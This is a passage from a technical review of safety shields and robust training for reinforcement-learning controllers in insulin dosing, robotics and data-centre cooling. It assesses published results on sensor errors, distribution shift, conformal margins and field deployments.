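The researchers then added a shield without retraining the policies. It takes the insulin doses that the policy ranks highest, pairs them with every meal size and predicts glucose over the next two hours. A neural network makes the predictions and adjusts to each patient by fitting their recent readings. If a prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield makes that action less likely:

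shielded policy = Softmax( log π(a | s) + M(s, a) )

Softmax turns the adjusted scores back into probabilities. M is zero for an action that passes the check and −5, −10 or −15 for one that fails.

| Setting | Average gain in time in range | Range across the eight methods | Methods with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with pump | 4.5 points | −0.2 to +8.1 | 0 |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 points | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 |
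| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 points | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 |

The paper's abstract highlights gains of 13 to 14 points, but these are for two methods in one of the three settings, type 2 with a pump. The paper also reports an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, which matches the results only if the average is limited to the six methods that improved. Its unshielded scores also vary between tables. PPO-Lagrangian averages 75.2% in the main comparison and 78.8% across the breakdown by diabetes type, so subtracting the gains from the earlier losses wouldn't give a reliable result.

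The shield's threshold of 80 mg/dL is above the medical limit of 70 to allow for prediction errors. The rule is

shield threshold = limit + ε

Kwon and colleagues prove that if, with probability at least 1 − α, the network doesn't overestimate glucose by more than ε at any time in the next two hours, any action that passes the check keeps glucose at or above the limit with at least the same probability. They set the margin at about twice the network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on its evaluation data.

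For unseen patients, however, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL, and it exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. These averages include errors in both directions, so they don't prove that the theorem's condition failed, but they make it doubtful that the condition held. The change of patient affected the shield's predictions as well as the policy. Engineers should therefore set such a margin from errors measured under changed conditions. If a model of the example plant has a typical error of 0.9 °C, a margin of twice that error puts the shield's threshold at 30.2 °C. If a heatwave doubles the error, the threshold has to drop to 28.4 °C.

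The shield also can't enforce a hard limit, because it discourages unsafe actions without forbidding them. Suppose the policy gives an unsafe action a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. A penalty of −5 lowers the unsafe action's probability to 5.7%. In a plant that acts every five minutes, that would mean about 16 unsafe commands a day if the situation persisted. A penalty of −15 makes the probability negligible. But if every action gets the same penalty, their probabilities don't change.

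Kwon and colleagues switch the predictive check off when blood glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the medical limit, because noise there caused repeated and unnecessary corrections. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule pushes the policy towards a rescue meal and away from insulin. A cooling shield with a similar gap would stop predicting as the air approached 32 °C, when predictions matter most.

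For the seven methods that trained successfully, the shield intervened in 28 to 34% of decisions. It made the simulations take 33 to 41 times as long, although a five-minute step still leaves plenty of time for the computation. When the researchers simulated patients who followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still added about 2 to 5 points to time in range. However, for each method and level of compliance, the paper reports the penalty setting that gave the highest time in range, which makes the results look better. All the tests were simulated, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the predictions.

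### When a fixed rule makes things worse

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, modelled on safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, and forces a meal when glucose is below 70. When glucose is above 250, it forces an insulin dose unless enough insulin is already active.

This shield lowered time in range in 18 of the 24 combinations of method and setting and raised the risk index in 23. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but increased high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. The rules responded to the current glucose reading, but insulin and food act with a delay, so one correction could overshoot and trigger the opposite one, which made glucose swing up and down.

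The predictive shield usually did better than the fixed rules because it accounted for delayed effects. With a very poor policy such as PCPO's, the fixed rules sometimes did better, since the predictive shield can only adjust the policy's probabilities.

### What carries over to energy plants

The test design is the most useful part for energy plants. Engineers can train a policy on one version of a plant, freeze it and run it on others with different heat capacities, start times and levels of fouling. The diabetes results are a good reason to do this even when a policy stayed well within its budget in training.

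The size of the loss doesn't carry over from glucose control to cooling. Engineers can write down and check a cooling plant's heat balance, and they can train on many simulated versions of it. Glucose is dangerous when it is too high or too low, whereas a rule that overcools mostly wastes electricity. A fixed rule is therefore less likely to harm a data hall than a patient, although it could still wear out chillers by repeatedly starting and stopping them, or use up the only spare.

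Time in range is also an average, so it has the same weakness as the average budgets discussed earlier. And the patients had nothing equivalent to a spare cooling unit, so the study gives no evidence about whether a policy preserves redundancy when conditions change.

### Errors in the readings

The earlier example of a chiller sensor that disagreed with the master sensor showed how a policy can follow a wrong reading to the limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) is an early general explanation of why constrained policies are vulnerable to such errors.

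A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost budget. Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, because otherwise it would be the best permitted policy. When tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy provably has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget, so it has no margin for a wrong reading. An energy reward that pushes a plant to its temperature limit creates the same situation.

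The worst-case tests added a small error to the readings at every step, chosen to maximise either the constraint cost or the reward. They covered policies trained with PID Lagrangian control in six simulated robot tasks. In one task, a car had to run fast without crossing boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. Errors of at most 0.05 in the simulator's units raised its average constraint cost from 0.16 to 184 per episode and its reward by 11%.

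A sensor error can make a controller look better while it becomes less safe. If the thermometer in the example plant reads 1 °C low, a policy that holds the reading at 32 °C holds the room at 33 °C and uses 4 kW less.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from one wrong reading:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε × ( p·C + γC / (1 − γ) )

Here ε is the size of the error, L is how sharply the policy's command probabilities change with the reading, C is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. If Lε is 0.01, C is 1 and γ is 0.99, one wrong reading can add at most about two violating steps. The bound is smaller for a policy that responds gradually to its readings. It grows quickly when the error lasts, as when a sensor drifts.

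Training against the two attacks kept the average cost under attack below 14 in all six tasks, but the policies earned 10 to 56% less reward when the readings were correct. Training with random noise instead hardly helped in the car task, where the attacks still raised the cost to 184.

Later work suggests that this defence is incomplete. *TCRL* (2026) reports that constrained training has limited robustness when errors are linked from one step to the next, and proposes a method for that case. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that adversarial training protected policies inconsistently. *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEVs under Observational Noise* (2024) studies the problem in hybrid vehicles, an application closer to energy use.

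These attacks use the most harmful sensor errors, so they overstate the danger from ordinary faults such as an ageing thermometer. For a cooling plant, engineers can learn more by testing a constant offset, a slow drift and a frozen reading. They should include errors that their fault detection would miss. In *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025), a model of a heating and cooling system could reliably detect sensor degradation only when the noise exceeded ±2.0 °C. An undetected offset of 2 °C would let the example plant run at 34 °C. Comparing a suspect sensor with healthy ones can help, but this requires redundant sensors, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes.

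If the policy and the shield share a sensor, one fault can feed false readings to both. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can also undermine the fallback, and recommends testing the safeguards separately and together.

### Tests on buildings, data centres and grids

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) tested policies for simulated buildings in climates they hadn't trained in. Policies did best in their own training climate and earned a lower average reward elsewhere. The losses were only hundredths of a point, and the paper doesn't establish whether they reflect a real difference in control.

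Rewards from different climates are hard to compare because hot weather can raise energy use whatever the controller does. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) found that the benefit of learned control varied markedly among five cities. Engineers should therefore compare the learned controller with a conventional one run under the same weather.

Extreme weather seems to be a bigger problem than an ordinary change of climate. According to *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023), policies trained on normal weather often fail when the weather becomes extreme or drifts over the years. Its method uses uncertainty to choose the training conditions. Training on more varied weather also helped in the simulated two-room data centre described earlier.

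*ADAPT* (2026) tested larger changes, from summer to winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, in both directions. It reports that its method, which plans with a learned model of the building, was substantially more robust than the alternatives. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the building itself during training. Its policy uses earlier readings to infer properties that no sensor measures, such as how slowly the building responds. For the example plant, engineers could vary the heat capacity and the start time in the same way, but the resulting policy would still have no guarantee outside the range they chose.

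In data centres, the load can change faster than the weather. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that forecast-based controllers perform poorly when computing jobs arrive in unexpected bursts. In simulations of extreme load spikes, the paper's controller had almost no thermal violations. It optimises against unfavourable load distributions and does not use reinforcement learning.

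*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* notes that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulated performance, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed. Field trials usually cover few such changes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a month-long trial of home heating and cooling, leaves other equipment, building types and climates to future work.

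Power grids change when operators take lines out of service or reconnect them. Malik says that learned policies generalise poorly to unseen grid layouts, and that the shield, which simulates each command, does not depend on the policy's training conditions. This is correct, but the shield does depend on the simulation matching the current grid. If a line is out of service and the simulation still includes it, the shield may approve a command that overloads other lines.

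### A test protocol

Before deployment, engineers should freeze the policy, the shield and all their settings, and test them on a simulated plant. The simulated plant must be separate from the shield's model. If one program serves as both, every change to the plant also updates the shield's model, so the shield's predictions stay perfect and the test can't reveal a mismatch like the 5% error above.

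Engineers can begin with conditions found in the site's records, continue to the worst that they consider credible, and then go further until a limit breaks. The last stage measures how much margin remains. The table gives a possible set of tests for the example plant with four units running, the spare idle and the air held at 28 °C, which is one degree below the ceiling:

| Change (illustrative) | Levels to test | What the plant can tolerate before one failure overheats it |
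|---|---|---|
| Heat load above 1,000 kW | 2%, 5%, 10% | nothing, because four units can't carry more |
| Capacity lost to fouling | 2%, 5%, 10% | nothing, for the same reason |
| Start time of the spare | 150, 180, 300 s | 160 s |
| Thermometer reads too low | 0.5, 1, 2 °C | 1 °C |
| Outdoor temperature | the site's record, then 2 and 5 °C above it | depends on how the chillers perform in heat |
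| Commands late or not carried out | one step late, a stuck valve, a unit that ignores its start command | depends on the local controllers |

The extra degree protects against a slow start or a wrong reading, but not against a higher load or fouling, which require more cooling capacity. The tolerances also can't all be used at once. If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C low, the spare has 140 seconds to start instead of 160, so engineers need to test changes in pairs as well as one at a time.

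In each test, a running unit should fail, at different times of day and from different starting states. Some runs should start in states the policy rarely reaches, such as a room at 31 °C with the spare idle. Engineers should test the policy, the shield and the fallback controller separately in simulation, then together, and then with one of them disabled. They should also repeat each test with the conventional controller, to find out whether the learned controller caused a violation or the plant could not have avoided one.

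An average temperature or a total energy figure isn't enough to judge the results. For every run, engineers should record:

- the highest true air temperature and the longest time above the limit, alongside what the sensors reported
- the temperature the room would reach after one more failure, at every step, and the number of units still available
- how often and by how much the shield changed a command, how often it did so unnecessarily, and how often it found no safe command
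- the time the shield took to respond, how often the fallback took over, and whether the plant recovered
- energy use, compared with the conventional controller under the same conditions

Each limit needs a separate count, because a combined score could hide a rise in one behind a fall in another. *RL2Grid*, for example, has one constraint cost for unmet demand or a grid that splits apart and another for overloaded lines. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) uses trends and prediction intervals, which can help distinguish a steady decline from ordinary variation.

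If 300 independent simulated failures cause no overheating, the true overheating rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without overheating. These figures apply only to the simulated conditions, so the engineers should record those conditions as the range in which the learned policy may run the plant. If the load, the weather or the state of the equipment goes outside that range, the fallback controller should take over, provided it has passed the same tests in those conditions.

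## Keeping a shield valid when the plant is uncertain or changes

Handing control to the fallback controller whenever conditions leave the tested range keeps the plant safe, but it gives up the energy savings for as long as those conditions last, which could be months with a fouled chiller. Engineers can avoid some of these handovers by making the guarantee hold for more than one version of the plant. They can design the shield for an uncertainty set, which is the range of plant behaviours the guarantee has to cover. They can also update the shield's model as readings arrive, or set the shield's margin from the size of the model's recent errors.

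### One shield for a range of plants

The budget-based shields described earlier require the probability of each event. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues removed this requirement with a robust shielding method that estimates the probabilities from data and protects against errors in the estimates.

A program first tries each command many times in each state that matters for safety, usually in a simulator, and counts the outcomes. It then estimates each outcome's probability and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval, around the estimate. Suppose the example plant's spare fails to start in 2 of 100 tests (illustrative, like all the plant's figures). The estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. With 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the estimate is still 2%, and the interval narrows to 1.2–3.1%.

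All the intervals have to be right at once. If the model contains 100 unknown probabilities and the engineers want 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.95% confidence. If 2 out of 100 starts failed, this raises the upper end of the interval from 7% to about 12%.

The program next calculates β(s), the upper bound on the unavoidable risk from state s, this time for the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

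β(s) = 1 if s breaks the rule, and otherwise

β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

Finally, the policy divides its violation budget q among the possible next states, as in the earlier method, but the budget must now suffice for the worst probabilities in the set:

max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q(s), with q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

Suppose the operator of the example plant accepts a 0.05% chance of overheating per day. With the spare idle at 29 °C or below, the room overheats only if a running unit fails, which happens on 1.1% of days, and the spare then doesn't start. If the chance that the spare doesn't start is 2%, as estimated, the risk is 0.022% a day, and a shield would let the policy idle the spare all day. If it is 7%, the upper end, the risk is 0.077% a day, so the robust shield lets the policy idle the spare for only 15.6 hours a day. If the true figure is 7%, the shield built on the estimate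 allows about 50% more risk than the operator accepted. After 1,000 test starts, the worst-case risk falls to about 0.033% a day, and the robust shield also permits idling all day.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the set as a whole, the shield is safe and allows every safe policy, although allowing every safe policy requires some further conditions and an exact β. The safety guarantee also holds for the real system if its probabilities lie inside the intervals.

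The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and command. A shield built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields kept to the limit but earned less with few samples. As the samples increased, their rewards came close to those of a shield with perfect knowledge. In a version of Pac-Man where commands sometimes misfired, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

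The proof is stronger evidence than the measurements, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes and one violation changes the measured rate by 6.7 percentage points. Averaging over training and three runs helps, but the experiments are still a weak check on the strictest limit, which allowed violations in 1% of episodes.

For a cooling plant, the bigger concern is where the samples come from. If they come from a simulator, the 95% confidence applies to the simulator's probabilities. If they come from the plant, the probabilities have to stay fixed while engineers collect the samples. At one test start a day, 1,000 starts take almost three years, and the spare wears a little in that time, which can change the probabilities.

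### Training for the worst case

Engineers can also use an uncertainty set in training. A robust CMDP looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those that stay within budget in the worst case:

maximise min_P J(π, P), subject to max_P J_C(π, P) ≤ d

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small grid where a short route to the target ran past hazards and a longer one avoided them. Every move worked as intended in training, but the agent could slip in the test. An ordinary constrained method learned the short route, while the robust method learned the longer one, giving up some reward to stay within its limit when moves went wrong.

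A robust CMDP is harder to solve than an ordinary one. The Lagrangian method depends on finding a penalty for violations at which the best permitted policy is also the best policy overall once violations are penalized. Ma and colleagues show that such a penalty may not exist when the plant is uncertain. In their counterexample, a command moves the system to another state with a probability between 25% and 75%. The worst case is 75% for the reward and 25% for the constraint, so the two are calculated for different plants. Whatever the penalty, the best policy then sends the command either always or never, although the best permitted policy sends it some of the time.

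Ma and colleagues put the gap between the true optimum and the version that replaces the constraint with a penalty at 21/22. That figure requires a total of 1, but no policy in their example can collect more than 2/9 in the worst case. With an achievable requirement of 1/9, their formulas give a reward of 1.70 for the best permitted policy and 1.73 for the penalty version, so the gap exists but is much smaller than the paper claims. They also concede that penalty-based methods may still converge.

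Their own method uses no price. It improves the constraint whenever the policy exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, and otherwise raises the reward while keeping a record of the best permitted policy so far. The tolerance is

δ = (a term that shrinks with training) + (a term proportional to c)

where c is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two plants in the set give to the same event. For a spare that fails to start between 0.2% and 7.0% of the time, c is about 0.07. More training doesn't remove the second term, so the guarantee gets looser as the uncertainty set grows, which is when operators need it most. An earlier version of the paper left this term out, and Ma and colleagues corrected the error after a public review discussion.

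*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) instead adjusts each new policy during training to meet the constraint for every plant in the set, and proves a bound on any remaining violation. Both methods limit an expected total, so the objections to average budgets still apply. Neither method checks commands at run time, so a shield is still needed to do that.

### Estimating the change while the plant runs

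An uncertainty set makes the policy cautious about every plant in it, including those that differ greatly from the real one. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) instead estimate which plant the controller is dealing with. Their shield adjusts to recent readings, as does the one in the diabetes study.

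Their method begins with a set of neural networks g₁ to g_k, trained on records from many versions of a system. During operation, a program predicts the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs:

s′ ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The networks stay fixed, and the program finds the weights b by fitting recent readings, which takes little computation. These weights describe the system. The policy receives them along with its other observations, and the shield uses them to predict the result of each command.

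For the example plant, a heat balance can replace the neural networks. The unknowns are the heat load and the share of their rated cooling that the units deliver. Suppose four units are at full output and the room warms by 0.005 °C per second. The plant is 50 kW short, but the cause could be either a load of 1,050 kW or fouling that has cut the cooling by 5%. If the program then runs five units at a rated 1,200 kW, the room cools by 0.015 °C per second in the first case and 0.014 °C in the second. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires varied commands and a precise thermometer. The start-up time of an idle spare is harder to estimate, because ordinary readings contain no information about it.

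Kwon and colleagues' shield acts only when the system is near a hazard. It samples several commands from the policy, predicts the next state for each and calculates a safety score:

score = predicted distance to the hazard − 2LΓ

Γ bounds the prediction error, and L converts that error into distance. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring safe commands. If no score is positive, it sends the command with the highest score anyway.

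Kwon and colleagues prove that

long-run violation rate ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε is the share of steps on which no command passes. They set δ to 2%. If ε is zero, a controller that acts every five minutes could still have almost six violations a day. If ε is 5%, it could have about 20. The method therefore reduces risk but can't enforce a hard limit.

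The experiments used simulated robots that had to avoid hazards or stay inside a region. Training multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests mostly used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5, and added hazards in three of the four tasks. The full method combined the shield with a training term that discourages risky commands. It consistently balanced reward and violations well on the unseen systems, even though the six competing methods received the true hidden values. Among those six, constrained policy optimization and Sauté had few violations but earned little reward.

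The results from the end of training are less consistent. The full method had fewer violations than its base algorithm in 19 of 32 combinations of task and number of sampled commands. With 50 sampled commands, it had fewer violations in seven of eight tasks, but its reward fell by 6 to 18% in six of them. No combination reached the intended limit of zero violations, and rates ranged from 0.5% to 2.65% of steps. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent pattern partly to prediction errors, which can make an unsafe command look safe.

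Knowing the hidden values doesn't solve the problem by itself. Six existing algorithms received them as inputs, but their total violations during training still roughly doubled for one of the robots when the physics varied between episodes, from 18 to 38 in the paper's units.

The hidden values changed only between episodes, so the tests don't show how the shield would perform if a chiller failed partway through one. The shield also applies no uncertainty margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors. In a cooling plant with five-minute steps, this would mean more than eight hours without a margin.

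Kwon and colleagues warn that operators may develop "false confidence" by trusting the probabilistic guarantee when its assumptions don't hold or when the training records barely cover extreme conditions. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection and testing it under more severe changes and rare events.

### Turning past errors into a margin

The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, which converts a record of past errors into a margin without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. A program sorts t past errors by size and takes the one in position

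q = (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Suppose a model of the example plant has made 19 predictions of the air temperature, with these errors in °C (illustrative):

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2

For δ = 10%, q is 18, and the margin is the eighteenth error, 0.9 °C. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with them, so the chance that it is no larger than 0.9 °C is at least 90%. A shield with this margin would keep the predicted temperature at or below 28.1 °C, instead of 29 °C, while the spare is idle.

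Stricter guarantees require much more data. With 19 errors and δ = 1%, the formula selects the twentieth error, which doesn't exist, so engineers would need at least 99 errors. For δ = 1 in 10,000, they would need 9,999 errors, or about 35 days of five-minute steps in unchanged conditions.

The guarantee fails when past errors no longer represent future ones. If a heatwave doubles every error and the shield keeps its old margin, only the eleven errors that were originally 0.4 °C or less stay within it. Coverage then falls from at least 90% to about 58%. A policy can cause a milder version of this problem itself. When it searches for commands that use little energy, it tends to find those for which the model predicts too low a temperature, so its errors may be worse than those on record.

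Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), let the margin respond to misses. After each step, the program updates the miss rate δₜ that it uses to choose the margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + k(δ − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and k sets how fast δₜ adjusts. A miss lowers δₜ and widens the margin, while each success narrows it slightly. Over a long period, the share of misses provably approaches the target, however the data change.

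That is an average over time, and the misses may come at the worst moments. Suppose k is 0.05 and the record is still the 19 errors above. If the model's errors stay small through a quiet night, 100 successes in a row raise δₜ from 10% to 60%, and the margin shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3 °C. If a hot day then begins and every prediction misses, δₜ takes twelve steps, or an hour, to fall back below 10%. The policy would spend that hour closer to the limit than at any time during the night. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum margin that good predictions can't reduce.

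Later work deals with this slow response. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds on performance over short periods and, unlike the 2021 analysis, doesn't require the size of the shift to be known in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested its method on artificial data that changed abruptly after 250 steps. After the change, the method stayed close to its target coverage of 90%, while the alternatives adapted poorly. In one setting it covered 90.5% of outcomes with intervals averaging 2.9 units wide, whereas four adaptive methods without retrospective adjustment covered 91 to 96% with intervals averaging 3.9 to 6.3 units. Narrower intervals would let a plant run warmer, so a better conformal method could save energy as well as protect the limit.

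### Replanning when the shield keeps refusing

A shield can stay valid after the plant changes and still prevent the policy from doing its job. The shield may repeatedly reject commands from a policy trained on the old plant and send a crude safe command each time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem for Dyna-Q, a learning method that keeps a table of command values and improves it using experience simulated in a model.

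At each step, their program checks whether the policy's commands are safe for the next N steps. If they are, it doesn't interfere. Otherwise, it copies the part of the value table that covers nearby states and updates the copy by simulating runs from those states, replacing every unsafe command as the shield would. It then uses the updated copy to choose a command, and a final check ensures that the command it sends is safe. The original table doesn't change, so the policy can return to its old route once the obstacle is gone.

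Jin and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds, each no larger than 7 × 7 cells. One gained new obstacles after training, and the other had a gate that stayed closed until the third step. The table compares average path lengths with the shortest safe path:

| Method | New obstacles | Late-opening gate |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | collided | collided |
| Shield that stops the agent | never arrived | 1.00 |
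| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Retrained policy | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Looking one step ahead was enough to find a way around the obstacles without retraining. Looking two steps ahead shortened the path slightly but took about 50% more computation per step in the first world. The shield that simply stopped did best at the gate, but only because the gate soon opened.

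Jin and colleagues call their approach robust to distribution shift. Their tests in two tiny grid worlds support this for route quality but not for safety, because the shield always had a correct model of where the obstacles were at that moment and a working fallback controller. Only the policy's knowledge was out of date. Jin and colleagues also say that their method doesn't ensure the best route around moving obstacles. Excluding every cell that one moving obstacle could reach in three steps would rule out up to 25 cells, more than half of either grid.

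Planned maintenance is the closest match in a cooling plant. The shield receives a signal that a unit is out of service, so its model is correct, but the policy may have trained only with all five units running. Rehearsal could find a safe command that uses less energy than running everything at full output. Rehearsal wouldn't help with an undetected fault, because the shield's model would then be wrong.

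### What caution costs in energy

None of these studies measured energy, so this comparison uses the example plant. The baseline is the plant's lowest-power safe option, four units at 29 °C. As before, each further degree of cooling adds 4 kW, and running all five units at 32 °C uses 3 kW more than the baseline.

| What the shield allows for (illustrative) | When the spare may be idle | Extra power |
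|---|---|---|
| Spare fails in up to 7% of starts, with a 0.05% daily risk limit | up to 29 °C, for 15.6 hours a day | 1 kW on average |
| Start time anywhere from 120 to 180 s | up to 27.5 °C | 6 kW, or 3 kW with all five units running |
| Start time measured recently as 130 s, with 10 s added | up to 28.5 °C | 2 kW |
| Conformal margin of 0.9 °C | up to 28.1 °C | 3.6 kW |
| Heat load of up to 1,050 kW | never | no safe option exists |

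Caution therefore adds between 1 and 3.6 kW wherever a safe option exists, if the operator picks the one that uses less power. This is at most about a tenth of the 35 kW saved compared with running five units at 24 °C. Measuring the start time saves a little power compared with assuming the worst case, but only 1 kW compared with running the fifth unit. The result would differ in a plant where idling a unit saves more power.

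When capacity is too low, as in the last row, caution cannot make up for the shortfall, so the operator has to cap the computing load or install another unit.

The nearest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues' simulated data hall, where planning for the fastest load rise on record raised total power by only about 1%. This suggests moderate caution in cooling adds little to power use, at least when engineers know which change to expect.

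### When two units fail together

Suppose the example plant has four units running at 29 °C with the spare idle, and a fault in a shared power supply stops two of them. The plant is now 500 kW short of cooling, so the room warms by 3 °C a minute and reaches 32 °C after 60 seconds. The spare starts delivering cooling a minute later, when the room is at 35 °C, but the temperature still rises by 1.5 °C a minute.

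Every protection in this section fails when failures coincide if its model includes only single failures. The robust shield doesn't account for a state that its model doesn't contain. An adaptive shield that reads the sensors every five minutes gets its first reading of the failures after the room has overheated. A conformal margin of 0.9 °C is too small because it was calculated from errors that never included a jump of 6 °C.

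The operator won't find the gap in data from ordinary operation. If each unit fails independently once a year, two of the four running units fail within two minutes of each other about once in 22,000 years. If their shared power supply fails once in 20 years, the double failure is about 1,100 times as likely. From records alone, the operator would need about 60 years without such a fault to conclude with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 20 years.

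Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that no number of samples can prove an event impossible. Their method therefore needs either a list of every possible transition or an assumed minimum probability for each. A fault rarer than that minimum can be missing from the model without affecting the stated confidence. Engineers have to use the wiring and piping diagrams to find shared faults, then add them to the uncertainty set by hand.

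Monitoring can detect some changes that the set leaves out:

| Signal | Change it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured warming minus predicted warming | extra heat load, fouling | faults in idle equipment |
| Width of the conformal margin | growing prediction errors | sudden failures |
| How often the shield intervenes or finds no safe command | operation outside its reliable range | errors that make unsafe commands look safe |
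| Timed test starts | a slow or broken spare | faults that arise between tests |
| Trip signals from units and power supplies | several units lost at once | gradual decline |

For this reason, Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting how often the shield acts along with its failures. An adaptive margin's width is more informative than its miss rate, because the method returns the miss rate to its target even after the plant has changed.

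Small changes in the plant take time to detect. An error of 10 kW in the heat load shifts the temperature by 0.3 °C over a five-minute step, which sensor noise could hide. A program can add up the differences between predicted and measured temperatures, subtracting 0.15 °C at each step to allow for noise. The sum passes an alarm level of 1 °C after seven steps, or 35 minutes. Once the alarm sounds, the old guarantee no longer applies, and the fallback controller should run the plant until engineers have updated the model and repeated the tests.

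A double failure leaves no time for this. The fallback controller has no more cooling available than the learned policy does, so the plant has to produce less heat. If a local controller starts the spare and cuts the computing load by 250 kW as soon as the two units stop, the room warms by 3 °C in two minutes and levels off at exactly 32 °C.

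## Judging a controller on a working plant

Calculations like these rely on start times, heat loads and wiring diagrams that may be wrong, so an operator also needs evidence from the plant itself. Several companies have published results from learned controllers on working plants, but they mostly report energy savings and whether temperatures stayed within limits, and say little about spare capacity.

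### What operators have reported

From 2016, neural networks recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. The operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found the manual work too demanding. Google then let the system control several data centres directly, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the networks predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets its safety constraints. Over nine months, the improvement in energy use per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. These figures are relative to performance before AI control, so they may include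 the effects of other changes to the plants.

Google built eight safety mechanisms around the controller. It estimates its confidence in each possible command and discards those with low confidence. Two layers of checks compare the chosen command first with the operators' list of constraints and then, on site, with the local control system's limits. The system stays in constant contact with the plant, monitors continuously for violations, and switches smoothly to a neutral state if one occurs. The site's older rules can run the plant without AI, and people can override any command.

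Google also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. A saving of 30% under that restriction is decent evidence that a controller can save a lot without using the whole range. Two of the changes Gamble and Gao mention, running more equipment and producing colder water than usual in winter, would tend to widen safety margins. Johnson Controls (2026) similarly claims that using redundant chillers improves annual energy consumption by 32%, although this is a manufacturer's figure for a plant design without a learned controller. But Gamble and Gao don't give the limits of Google's range or any results from equipment failures.

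*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* leaves open whether Google's system is reinforcement learning or predictive control, which chooses commands using a model's forecasts. But Luo and colleagues say their controller builds on expertise from Google's data centres, and the two systems choose commands in much the same way. Which label is right makes little difference to the safety margins, because the incentive to save energy is the same either way.

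Zhan and colleagues give the most detailed account of a deployment. They trained their policy offline, meaning only on existing records, with 15 to 20 months of data logged every five minutes in each of two server rooms. The policy set the fan speeds and valve openings of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. Temperature limits entered training only as penalties in the reward. The operator let the policy control four units per room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven.

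The reported savings of 14 to 21% are reductions in the energy these units used relative to the energy the servers used. They don't include the chillers that supply the cold water, although the water temperature and pump speed stayed about the same when the policy took over. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, came from controlling every unit. Those two tests lasted about 55 and 24 hours in the autumn, and the baseline for each was part of one day in May.

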